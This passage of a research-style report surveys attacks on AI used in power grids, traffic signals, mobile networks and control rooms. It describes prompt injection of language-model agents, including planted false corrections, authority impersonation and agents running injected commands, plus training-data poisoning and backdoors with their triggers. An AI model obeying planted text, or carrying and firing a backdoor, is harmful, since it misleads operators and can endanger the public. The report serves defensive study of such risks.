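The strength of the attacks used in training also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effects of false inputs build up over a run, so an attack of fixed strength tends to be either too destructive or too weak. If every training run ends in a blackout within minutes, the controller can learn little about what it should have done. The paper's method adjusts the attack strength to the situation so that the task always remains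 solvable. With moderate settings, controllers trained this way withstood a wide range of attack strengths and maintained their performance under normal conditions.

In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), grid controllers received lower rewards during training when an opponent was present, but their results varied less between runs. The paper interprets this as a sign of more robust policies. The lower variation shows that training was more consistent, but the controllers could still perform consistently badly against attackers that were not part of their training.

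### Traffic signals

A traffic signal is simpler to control than a grid, and can be simpler to attack. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a real junction in Cologne, using traffic measured there. Every ten seconds, a reinforcement-learning controller chooses which directions get a green light, based on each lane's queue length and how long the first vehicle has waited. It gets these figures from radio messages sent by vehicles or roadside devices.

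The attacker controls the reports for one of the four roads into the junction and can only add nonexistent vehicles to them. Saleh and colleagues compared attackers who knew different amounts. Two of the attackers first built an imitation of the controller, one by watching all four roads and the other by watching only its own. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds, which was 5.3 without an attack.

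| Attacker | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports random extra vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Always reports as many as allowed | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Imitation built from one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Imitation built from all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always exaggerated as much as possible did at least as much damage as the attackers who had an imitation of it. Even full access to the controller's parameters hardly helped. An attacker with this access, also limited to adding vehicles on one road, caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds with ten vehicles per lane. It is obvious here that the attacker should exaggerate the queue, since a longer queue gets more green time. On a power grid, an attacker has to work out which of hundreds of readings to change, and whether to raise or lower them.

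With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own road fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. A driver could therefore have a selfish reason to carry out this attack.

The longest average wait in the table is still shorter than the 38.9 seconds that Saleh and colleagues measured for a fixed-time signal at the same junction. If that comparison is fair, switching off the AI during this attack would make traffic worse. However, a well-tuned fixed plan might do better than theirs, and a few drivers can wait very long even when the average is short. When they removed the limits and let an attacker alter every reading in either direction, the average wait reached 56.4 seconds, well above the fixed signal's, but they considered that attack impossible in practice.

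The attack also worked on five other controllers, trained separately in the same way. Ten false vehicles per lane raised their average wait from about 5.4 seconds to 11.9. The attack still worked when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier. All the results come from one simulated junction, though. In a city, the queues might spread to neighbouring signals, or those signals might relieve them.

Encrypting the messages wouldn't stop an attacker who has taken over a legitimate device. Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reports are physically plausible, but haven't yet tested this. A lane can hardly gain twenty cars in ten seconds, so a rule that limits how fast a reported queue may grow should catch the crudest version of the attack. An attacker could evade this rule by increasing the false queue gradually.

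### Railways and air traffic

Measured results are much scarcer for railways. The most relevant programme is AI4REALNET, the EU-funded project behind the INESC TEC study. It develops and tests AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, gives a budget of about €4 million and a duration from October 2023 to March 2027. The partners include the grid operators RTE, in France, and TenneT, in the Netherlands and Germany.

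The project's test plan contains 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025. For each sector, the researchers have built programs that imitate cyberattacks and failures, and they measure how well the AI recovers. They use the simulators Grid2Op for power, Flatland for trains and BlueSky for aircraft. The report gives no measured result for an attack on a railway controller.

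A misled rail controller would most likely cause delays. Signalling equipment normally stops two trains from entering the same stretch of track, regardless of the timetable, so a false train position would be more likely to cause bad routing decisions than a collision. The project's railway tests could help determine how long the delays would last and how far they would spread.

AI4REALNET also plans to test people and AI together, which the studies of grid controllers above did not do. The project has developed a tool meant to predict when a controller is about to fail. Bessa describes the AI mainly as an assistant whose suggestions operators can adopt or ignore. An operator who rejects a harmful suggestion would prevent the damage that the INESC TEC study measured. But the operator may be looking at the same false readings as the AI, and then the suggestion will seem sensible.

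### Mobile networks

The best evidence from real equipment comes from mobile networks. Some operators are moving to open radio access networks, in which software from different companies can manage the base stations. The fastest of these programs make decisions within 10 milliseconds to one second, too quickly for anyone to review them. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way to build such programs.

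The most realistic attack tests, however, targeted other kinds of models. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) built a small 4G and 5G network with real radio signals, then attacked a classifier that recognises interference from a jammer. When the classifier detects interference, the network switches to a more suitable way of encoding data. The attacker could read and alter the classifier's input, for instance through another program with too many permissions, and used the classifier's past outputs to build an imitation of it.

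Calculating a separate change for each input was often too slow. It took 1.4 seconds with one imitation model and 4 seconds with another, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the inputs, respectively, went through unaltered. The attackers solved this by preparing a single change in advance that worked on most inputs. One of the strongest versions reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 37%, worse than random guessing. On the live network, a jammer then caused more transmission errors and lower data rates because the network no longer adapted to the interference.

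Gajjar and colleagues tested a second program on an emulator, a machine that imitates a large network. This program saves energy by switching off extra cells when few people are using them. The attack made it switch off two of the six extra cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, which became congested, and data speeds dropped suddenly. Users stayed connected, so the loss of service was partial.

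Both programs remained vulnerable after the researchers applied standard defences. Adversarial training protected the interference classifier better than the alternative they tried, because the attacker had to make larger changes, but it didn't stop the attack.

The attacker may also be a business partner. Companies increasingly share radio masts, and some may earn more when their cells serve more users. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues connected a simulated radio network to real open-source control software and had one cell report false performance figures. The software predicted that users would get better service there and sent the cell 248.5% more users than it should have had. A detector classified each cell's reports with 99.2% accuracy by comparing them with those of the whole network.

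Aizikovich and colleagues cite an earlier study of a reinforcement-learning controller that decides which cell each phone should use. False measurements cut the share of users with adequate coverage by up to 50%, while jamming cut it by up to 25%. Adversarial training made that controller more robust as well.

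## Misleading language-model assistants and agents

An attacker can mislead a language model by putting a plainly worded instruction or false statement in text the model will read. To mislead a forecasting model or a controller, the attacker has to change numbers and work out which way each change will move the output. The harm from a misled language model depends on whether its answer goes to a person, to another program or directly to the equipment.

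### What operators use language models for

Infrastructure companies use or are trying out language models to search manuals, sort incidents by urgency, plan maintenance and draft switching steps, the ordered instructions for disconnecting and reconnecting equipment. Some models can also run other software, for example to calculate power flows. Developers usually call such a model an agent when it chooses which programs to run and in what order.

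Most known routine use of these assistants and agents is office work. The clearest example is the California grid operator's system, whose agents review hundreds of planned outages each night and leave the decisions to staff. PJM, the largest American grid operator, and the utility Duke Energy have had some success using AI to connect new power plants faster, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*, though these tools may not be language models.

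Real-time help for operators is at an earlier stage. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to provide it. In a trial described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o received 31 measurements from a laboratory rig that imitates a small nuclear reactor. The model correctly attributed the lack of power to fully inserted control rods, not a fault, and suggested a start-up procedure in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates. The trial involved an ordinary start-up, so it provides little evidence of how the assistant would handle text from an attacker.

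*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four research prototypes of agent systems that can carry out grid actions. Only one was reported to test an action's consequences in a simulation first. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. Users can change one part of a set-up at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, or make a task harder until the model fails. The department's announcement, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), gives no results.

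Staff may use these models more than official projects suggest. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, warns of "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records. For example, if an engineer pasted an alarm log containing an attacker's text into a public chatbot, the company might never find out why the engineer received bad advice.

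### Why a document can mislead a model

Conventional software keeps commands and data separate. If someone types "delete all files" into a spreadsheet cell, the program deletes nothing, because it treats the text as data. A language model receives its input as one sequence of text: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents it has looked up and the results from other programs. It calculates its answer from the whole sequence.

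Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and can train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the marks are part of the same text, and the model can still fail to follow that priority. Developers also cannot just train a model to ignore every instruction in a document. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, points out that real agents often have to follow what they read, such as a configuration file. A maintenance assistant, for example, needs to follow the steps in a repair manual.

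Planted text can affect more than an agent's written answer. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that the text can influence which program the agent calls, what values it enters and how it interprets the results.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that someone who plants text can't control whether or when an agent reads it. This is the attacker's main handicap, but security logs are an exception because they record what intruders do. An intruder's failed request may end up in a log, and an assistant that sorts security incidents is likely to read it soon afterwards. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of prompt injection because the attacker's text is part of the evidence the assistant has to examine.

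### A corrupted source in the control room

Thapa and colleagues use a hypothetical scenario to describe how such an attack might affect a power grid. A transmission operator uses a supplier's assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant looks things up in manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures. An attacker corrupts one of these sources or a model update.

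During an emergency, the assistant recommends a diagnostic or switching step that is plausible but unsafe. The operator is short of time and information, has too many alerts, and accepts the step because it appears to follow procedure. The step puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Recovery takes longer because other tools then reuse the same wrong information and it is unclear whether the supplier or the operator should investigate.

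A plausible step can still be unsafe. Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 180 MW. Each carries 60 MW and can carry up to 100 MW. Staff receive a false advisory to take a line out for inspection whenever a certain minor alarm appears. On a normal day, the other two lines then carry 90 MW each and nobody loses power, so staff may follow the advice safely several times. But if a storm has already brought down one line, taking out another puts all 180 MW on the last one. Its protective equipment soon disconnects it, and the city loses power.

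The attack fails if anyone notices the corrupted source, if the assistant doesn't use it, or if the operator rejects the advice. A power-flow calculation before switching would also expose the overload, unless the attacker has corrupted its data too. Thapa and colleagues don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is. Experiments have tested parts of it, mostly the model's response.

### False statements in maintenance documents

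*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on six kinds of industrial paperwork, including work orders that the models wrote from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Planted text changed the output as intended in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The rate ranged from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and was 55.8% for GPT-4o. Three of the five were small, older models with downloadable weights, so the average is a poor guide to the best current models.

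False information worked better than an order to ignore previous instructions, succeeding in 97% of the maintenance trials across all models. The Claude model never followed such an order but accepted false information in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o accepted it every time. A likely reason is that a correction looks like normal paperwork, since a real technician might well note that an earlier reading was wrong.

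Text hidden in a source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for text added to the end of the request. The first method is more relevant to a utility, because outsiders can supply documents but normally can't edit staff requests. Watson and colleagues didn't simulate any physical effect or test whether a technician would have acted on the false work orders.

Agents that run commands can do damage sooner. In *LogJack* (2026), eight models diagnosed faults in cloud systems from logs that contained planted commands. Llama 3.3 70B ran the commands word for word in 86.2% of trials in the test's active mode. The test did not cover operational technology, but utilities also use cloud systems.

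### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting closer to a control room. Five copies of a model acted as a nuclear plant's operating team, in roles such as senior reactor operator and safety adviser. An attacker could send them up to ten messages per session, either by posing as an outsider, a manager or a supplier, or through a compromised AI helper. The attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost any of six critical safety functions. The plant was a simplified text simulation, so the results concern the team's decisions, not reactor physics.

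Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models. The attacks succeeded in 8.7% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% against both GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B, and 12.1% against Gemma 4 26B. No session succeeded against all four models, but 50 succeeded against at least one. Requiring several different models to agree on each action might therefore block many attacks. This defence is untested and could delay legitimate actions in an emergency.

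Attacks written specifically for each model succeeded much more often than the replayed ones, in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in the replay but failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini against the new attacks, so a good score against a fixed set of attacks doesn't guarantee protection from an attacker who adapts. Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy against both models.

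The safeguards had opposite effects on the two models. The table shows the share of these newly written attacks that succeeded.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No optional safeguards | 27.1% | 36.4% |
| All ten safeguards | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| All ten, normal start, no safety adviser | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| All ten, normal start, with safety adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

The safety adviser was also a language model, and the Claude version approved many requests from impostors that the GPT version opposed. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the safeguards missed some of the Claude team's harmful messages because they were in ordinary prose rather than the format the safeguards check. The last two rows each rest on 72 sessions per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a buyer can't assume that a safeguard tested with one model will work with another.

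### Agents that approve solar power

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated the physical result in more detail. An agent decides whether to approve requests from solar plants on a local grid to export more power. Exporting more raises the voltage, which must stay within 5% of normal. Xia tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a grid with 123 junctions and 26 solar systems. The agents could run state estimation, predict the effect of a request with a computer model of the grid, read smart meters and try out part of the increase first.

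The attacker falsified the solar plants' data so that the voltage looked lower than it was. A simple program that relied on the voltage estimate allowed all 29 unsafe requests. The language models usually compared the estimate with the smart meters without being told to, and never approved an unsafe request in full.

Xia then added a note in which the company that manages the solar plants said no verification was needed. Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. With only 29 requests, even Opus's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

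The note worked only when combined with the false data, because it discouraged the check that would have exposed the data as false. An intruder at the management company might be able to send both. The harm would have been limited, since the unsafe requests raised the voltage to at most 6.5% above normal. That can strain equipment or make solar plants disconnect, but it is much less severe than a blackout.

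The models were also cautious when there was no attack and the request was safe, allowing only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power.

### Advice, action and the largest possible harm

An attack on an assistant that only advises is less likely to succeed than one on an agent that acts alone, because someone has to accept the bad advice. If planted text misleads the model one time in ten and staff accept half of its bad suggestions, one attack in twenty succeeds, compared with one in ten for the agent.

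Human approval doesn't reduce the largest possible harm, though. An operator who can switch off any line can be persuaded to switch off the wrong one. Narrow permissions do reduce it. If *A* is the set of actions an agent can take and *h*(*a*, *s*) is the harm that action *a* would do when the grid is in state *s*, the worst single action causes

H = max *h*(*a*, *s*), over all *a* in *A*.

Removing dangerous actions from *A* lowers H no matter how thoroughly an attacker has misled the model. In Xia's experiment, the agent could change only the export limits of a few solar plants, so it could raise the local voltage but couldn't disconnect a city.

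Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the grid as well as the agent's permissions. In the three-line example, switching off one line is harmless on a normal day but can black out the city after the storm. Limiting each action isn't enough either, because an agent that can act repeatedly could switch off the lines one after another. Xia's *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant that can use only listed tools, can take a limited number of steps and needs an operator's approval. According to Xia, the model can't bypass these limits.

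Limits on an assistant's access to computers matter as much as limits on its access to equipment, as the Binance theft showed.

### What the defences achieve

Developers of general-purpose assistants haven't solved prompt injection. *Skill-Inject* (2026) cites attacks that still work on mature products such as GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. One defence isolates untrusted text so that it can't influence which actions an agent takes, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* warns that this can make agents much less useful for complex tasks. Human checks are another defence, but they add delay.

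Filters that look for suspicious wording stop only some attacks. Rafy compared defences on a simulated grid with 14 junctions, using a random program in place of a language model. The program proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 attacks because Rafy had set it to do so, so this figure doesn't show how easily real models are misled. A text filter halved the number of unsafe actions that got through, to 210. It caught obvious commands but missed disguised ones and false procedures.

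A second program, which calculated each action's effect on the grid before allowing it, stopped all 421. Such a check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the text. But it used the same grid data that Rafy used to decide which actions were unsafe. When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than the data showed, the check let through 30% of unsafe actions.

Xia compared written rules with a check that the agent can't bypass. The table shows how many unsafe requests led to excessive voltage, both under the attack with the note and when the grid's records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase (one of three separate circuits that carry the power).

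| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data and note, no safeguard (of 29) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| With rules in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With an outside check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong records, no safeguard (of 23) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With rules in the prompt | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| With an outside check | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rules stopped the attack, but when the records were wrong, Sonnet and Opus did slightly worse with the rules than without them, though the differences are too small to be conclusive. The approvals in these cases all satisfied the rules as written, which were cruder than the outside check.

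The outside check works because it uses data the attacker doesn't control. Suppose the limit is 1.05 times normal voltage, the true voltage is 1.045 and the request would add 0.010. False solar data put the voltage at 1.035, so an ordinary check predicts 1.045 and approves. The outside check starts from a smart-meter reading of 1.045, so it predicts 1.055 and refuses. In a larger test without language models, the ordinary check approved 95% of unsafe requests under attack and Xia's approved 3.1%. Xia's check also refused 22% of safe requests, though all of these were within 1% of the limit. Attacks designed to defeat it got 20% of unsafe requests through.

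In another experiment, Xia offered the check to Haiku and Sonnet as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, and making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining failures were requests that the check had wrongly approved. With careful models, making the check more accurate may therefore help more than requiring its use. A compulsory check still protects when the model is less careful or the note is more persuasive.

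A check can also be too strict for an emergency. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repair a simulated grid with overloaded lines. When the check allowed only actions that fixed every overload at once, the model failed in all 21 attempts, because each repair needed several steps. Their own check tries each action on a copy of the grid and allows it if it overloads no new lines and increases no existing overload by more than about 5%. With this check, all 21 attempts succeeded.

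Checking each line separately matters because a check on the total would allow one line's overload to grow as long as the total fell. If two overloads of 10 units become 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is now almost twice as overloaded.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the model 60 times with planted instructions and false readings. None of the attacks left the grid worse than if the model had done nothing, or led to a false report that the grid had recovered. But some attacks told the model to make tiny, harmless adjustments that never fixed the problem. Zhou and colleagues didn't count such a delay as a success for the attacker, though on a real grid it would add to the resilience loss. A check can block a harmful action but can't make a misled model propose a useful one, so operators would also need a time limit after which staff or a conventional controller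 takes over.

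## Corrupted training data and shared suppliers

Most of the attacks described so far alter a model's inputs. Data poisoning and backdoors put the fault in the model itself, so an operator might expect to find it by testing the model before installing it.

### How a backdoored model passes its tests

The usual test is to run the model on past data and measure how often it is right. This catches a bad model but not a well-made backdoor. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), a backdoored model should give the same answers to clean inputs as an equivalent clean model. If f is the clean model, f′ the backdoored one, τ the trigger and t the output the attacker wants, then

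f′(x) = f(x) for any ordinary input x, but f′(x + τ) = t.

Testing a backdoored model on ordinary inputs does not show how it behaves when the attacker's trigger is present. If a clean model would have scored 95% on those inputs, the backdoored one will too.

A larger test helps only if the trigger sometimes occurs by chance. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test of n inputs has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of including at least one such input. For a pattern that occurs once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 has a 1% chance. An attacker can also choose a pattern that never occurs naturally, which reduces the chance to zero. Even if the test included one triggered input, a single extra error in 10,000 would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, probably too small a drop to prompt an investigation.

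### Backdoors in forecasters and detectors

Experiments on infrastructure models come fairly close to this ideal. Chen, Xie and colleagues put a backdoor in a model that forecasts solar and wind output on four simulated local grids (*Mind the Intention*, 2026). Xiang, Yang and colleagues attacked long-range forecasts of electricity, weather and exchange-rate data (*BadTime*, 2025).

Other researchers have targeted detectors and classifiers. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a model that detects voltage faults on a simulated grid with 123 junctions. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, attacked an intrusion detector using network traffic from a small industrial pump system. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) covers an attack on a model that recognises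 how a radio signal encodes its data.

| Model | Training data altered | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind forecaster | Share not stated | Operating cost 18.5% above the ideal (clean model: 1.3%) | Forecast error about 4% to 16% higher |
| Long-range forecasters | 10%, though 1% also worked | Forecast moved towards a shape the attacker chose | Forecast error 0.7% higher on average |
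| Fault detector | 10% or more | Faults classified as normal operation | Accuracy 84% (clean model: 87%) |
| Intrusion detector | 2% | 78% to 98% of malicious samples accepted, depending on the attack | Still accurate |
| Radio-signal classifier | 5% | About 95% misclassified | Accuracy maintained |

The fault detector's accuracy fell three points to 84%, but a buyer would not notice the drop because they would have no clean version of the same model to compare it with.

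Chen and colleagues chose the hours at which a wrong forecast would cost the most, so their attack did more damage than an earlier one that distorted the forecast further. In one case the model predicted too much solar power, which left the grid's batteries with too little energy for the evening. The operator had to buy power at peak prices and cut back electric car charging. If the operator couldn't restrict charging, the planning software found no workable schedule. Across the tests, though, voltages left their permitted range less than 1% of the time on average, so most of the damage was financial.

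In the intrusion-detector test, the attacker supplied only harmless traffic with correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed the attack. The cruder method of relabelling malicious traffic as harmless required changing 35% to 60% of the labels, although that figure is for an attack that always succeeds. Chathoth and Lee also tried a standard check for two distinct groups in the model's internal calculations, one for genuine harmless traffic and one for disguised attacks, but it didn't separate them.

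All these attackers need access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to present the trigger. The second step is easy against an intrusion detector, because the intruder's own traffic carries the trigger. Against a forecasting model, the attacker has to alter sensor readings or a data feed, and an attacker who can do that could try an ordinary adversarial input instead. The advantage of a backdoor is that the attacker has already trained the model to respond to a particular change and doesn't have to find its weaknesses later.

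Xiang and colleagues tested defences against backdoors in a scenario where a utility sends its data to an outside company for training and the attacker controls that company. Of these defences, only retraining the model on half of the original training data removed the backdoor almost entirely. A utility that kept its data could do this, but one that bought a finished model probably couldn't.

### How little poison a language model needs

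Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%, which could make poisoning impractical for models trained on very large amounts of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

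Inserting 250 documents was enough at every model size tested, while 100 was too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, whereas 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger training sets therefore gave no protection within this range, and they give an attacker more places to insert the documents.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and operators would notice it quickly. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In these tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Fine-tuning is also closer to what a vendor does when it adapts a general model for utilities, often with examples written by outside contractors.

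Another backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened it, but how quickly depended on how the researchers had planted it. A vendor's own training might therefore remove a backdoor from a base model, but an operator can't rely on this.

### Poisoning that tests can catch

Some poisoning makes a model worse all the time, so an ordinary test can reveal it. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed readings recorded during attacks into supposedly normal data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, then trained eleven detectors on it. Such contamination can also happen by accident, for example when someone exports an archive without the labels that mark an incident.

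Adding attack readings to the training data, equal to 1% of the normal data, cut the best detector's score from 0.881 to 0.440 out of 1. That detector is a neural network that examines sequences of readings. The score of another detector, which measures how far a reading is from similar ones in the training data, fell from 0.848 to 0.335. PCA, a much simpler method that summarises the readings by their main patterns, started at 0.813 and fell by at most 0.045, even when the added readings equalled 10% of the normal data.

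A buyer who compared only the clean scores would have chosen one of the fragile detectors. However, the test may exaggerate the difference, because the added readings often came from the same attacks as the test readings, sometimes from adjacent moments. This makes a detector that relies on similarity especially likely to mistake the test attacks for normal operation.

Corrupted training data can also affect models used to set power stations' output. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) describes how training on slightly altered demand data can make such a model recommend more generation than necessary, or settings the grid can't use.

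Ozbek and colleagues kept their test data clean. If an operator takes the training and test data from the same corrupted archive, the test may show nothing wrong. A separately stored set of test data, with labels checked by engineers, would guard against this.

### From training data to the control room

Training data may be corrupted several companies away from the operator. Suppose a company trains a general forecasting model on public data. A vendor adapts the model for electricity demand, adds software and sells the product to grid operators, then sends them a new version every few months. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call a company that develops a general-purpose model an upstream provider and one that sells a product containing it a downstream provider. The operator usually contracts with the downstream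 provider, which may know little about the original training data.

Thapa and colleagues count everything needed to build and run an AI system as part of its supply chain, including the people or programs that label data, the cloud services and the hardware. The further a part of this chain is from the operator's premises, the less of it the operator can inspect.

| Step | What an attacker could corrupt | What the operator can inspect |
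|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records, labels or the programs that prepare them | Documentation of how the supplier collected, labelled and maintained the data, and perhaps samples |
| Base model | The training process or the finished file | Developer, version, signature and published test results |
| Vendor's product | Data for further training, reference documents or software libraries | List of components, and results on test data the vendor has never seen |
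| Update | The new model or the channel that delivers it | Signature, version, and differences between the old and new models' answers |
| Operator's own system | Archives used for retraining, or settings | Access records, stored data and permissions |

In March 2026, agencies from eight countries issued advice on these risks, introduced in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*. The guidance includes questions for buyers, such as where their training data comes from and how they ensure its quality. Knowing the source and checking the quality makes accidental contamination less likely, but protects less well against a deliberate backdoor, because 250 poisoned documents could come from a source that looks respectable.

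### Ten operators, one supplier

A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a faulty part or supplier. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance per year that an attacker compromises their AI component and makes it fail. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the whole risk comes from one shared supplier, either all ten fail or none do, so the chance is 1%.

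| | Independent risks | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.011% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at that average would see no difference. Neither would a single operator, because its own risk is 1% however the others buy their software. Sharing a supplier makes a year without any failures more likely. But when something does go wrong, no unaffected operator is left to lend staff, equipment or power.

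Real operators share only some of their risk. If each has a 0.9% risk of its own and a further 0.1% from the shared supplier, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the chance if they shared all their risk, but far more than the 10⁻²⁰ if their risks were independent.

A compromised supplier doesn't guarantee that every operator's system will fail, because the attacker still has to get the backdoor's trigger into each operator's data, and some operators may run a different version. But the attacker could activate the backdoor everywhere on the day it would do most harm, whereas independent failures would probably fall on different days.

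### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of July 2024 shows how fast a shared fault can spread. Organisations in many industries use CrowdStrike's security software to monitor their computers for intrusions. On 19 July the company sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the update disrupted hospitals, banks and broadcasters the same day. Many of these organisations were connected only by their use of the same product. The outage was an accident, not an attack on AI, and the faulty file was not a learned model.

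The fault had also passed CrowdStrike's tests because they lacked the condition that set it off, much as tests of a backdoored model can miss its trigger. The software received only 20 input values, but earlier tests accepted anything in the 21st position, so it never looked for the missing value. The first update that required a specific value there made the software look for it, which crashed the computers.

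A backdoor could be harder to catch early than the CrowdStrike fault, which crashed computers as soon as they installed the update. If customers had installed that update on different days, the rest would have known of the problem from the first crashes. A dormant backdoor causes no visible fault until someone uses it, and by then every customer may have installed it.

### Are large suppliers safer?

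A large supplier can afford security specialists, test its models more thoroughly and send one repair to every customer. Many small operators can't do this, and water utilities that leave their controllers exposed are unlikely to guard a model's training data any better. Telling each small operator to build its own model could replace one well-protected target with many poorly protected ones.

Suppose the shared supplier's yearly risk is 0.2%, a fifth of the average operator's. Expected failures per year then drop from 0.1 to 0.02. If ten failures do ten times the harm of one, sharing is better.

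But harm may grow faster than the number of failures, because neighbouring operators that fail together can't help each other and failures can spread through physical connections. If harm grows with the square of the number, ten simultaneous failures do 100 times the harm of one. The expected harm is then 0.2 units a year with the safer supplier and about 0.11 with independent operators. The supplier would have to be about nine times as safe as an independent operator for the expected harm to be equal.

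Little public data exists for estimating the real ratio. A large supplier is also a more attractive target, so its better security has to hold off more determined attackers. Central repair also has limits. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days in some organisations. A faulty model would be easier to replace if the computer running it still worked and the supplier had a clean earlier version.

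The argument for large suppliers is therefore convincing for a small utility whose failure others could absorb, but much weaker for neighbouring grid operators that rely on each other in an emergency.

### Component inventories and signed updates

Operators can't manage a shared dependency they don't know about. A component inventory, or bill of materials, lists the data sets, models and software in a product, with their versions and suppliers. The 2026 guidance refers readers to CycloneDX's standard format for machine learning inventories, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

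When someone discovers a backdoor in a base model, operators with an inventory can look up whether they use that model instead of waiting for each vendor to tell them. Before buying a second product as a backup, they can also check that it isn't built on the same model as the first, since products from different vendors may share one. Thapa and colleagues warn, however, that the tools for making AI inventories are immature, so operators often can't list everything their products depend on.

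A signature stops an attacker from replacing the model file on its way to the operator. The supplier calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. The operator's computer recalculates the code and checks it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one parameter since the supplier signed the file.

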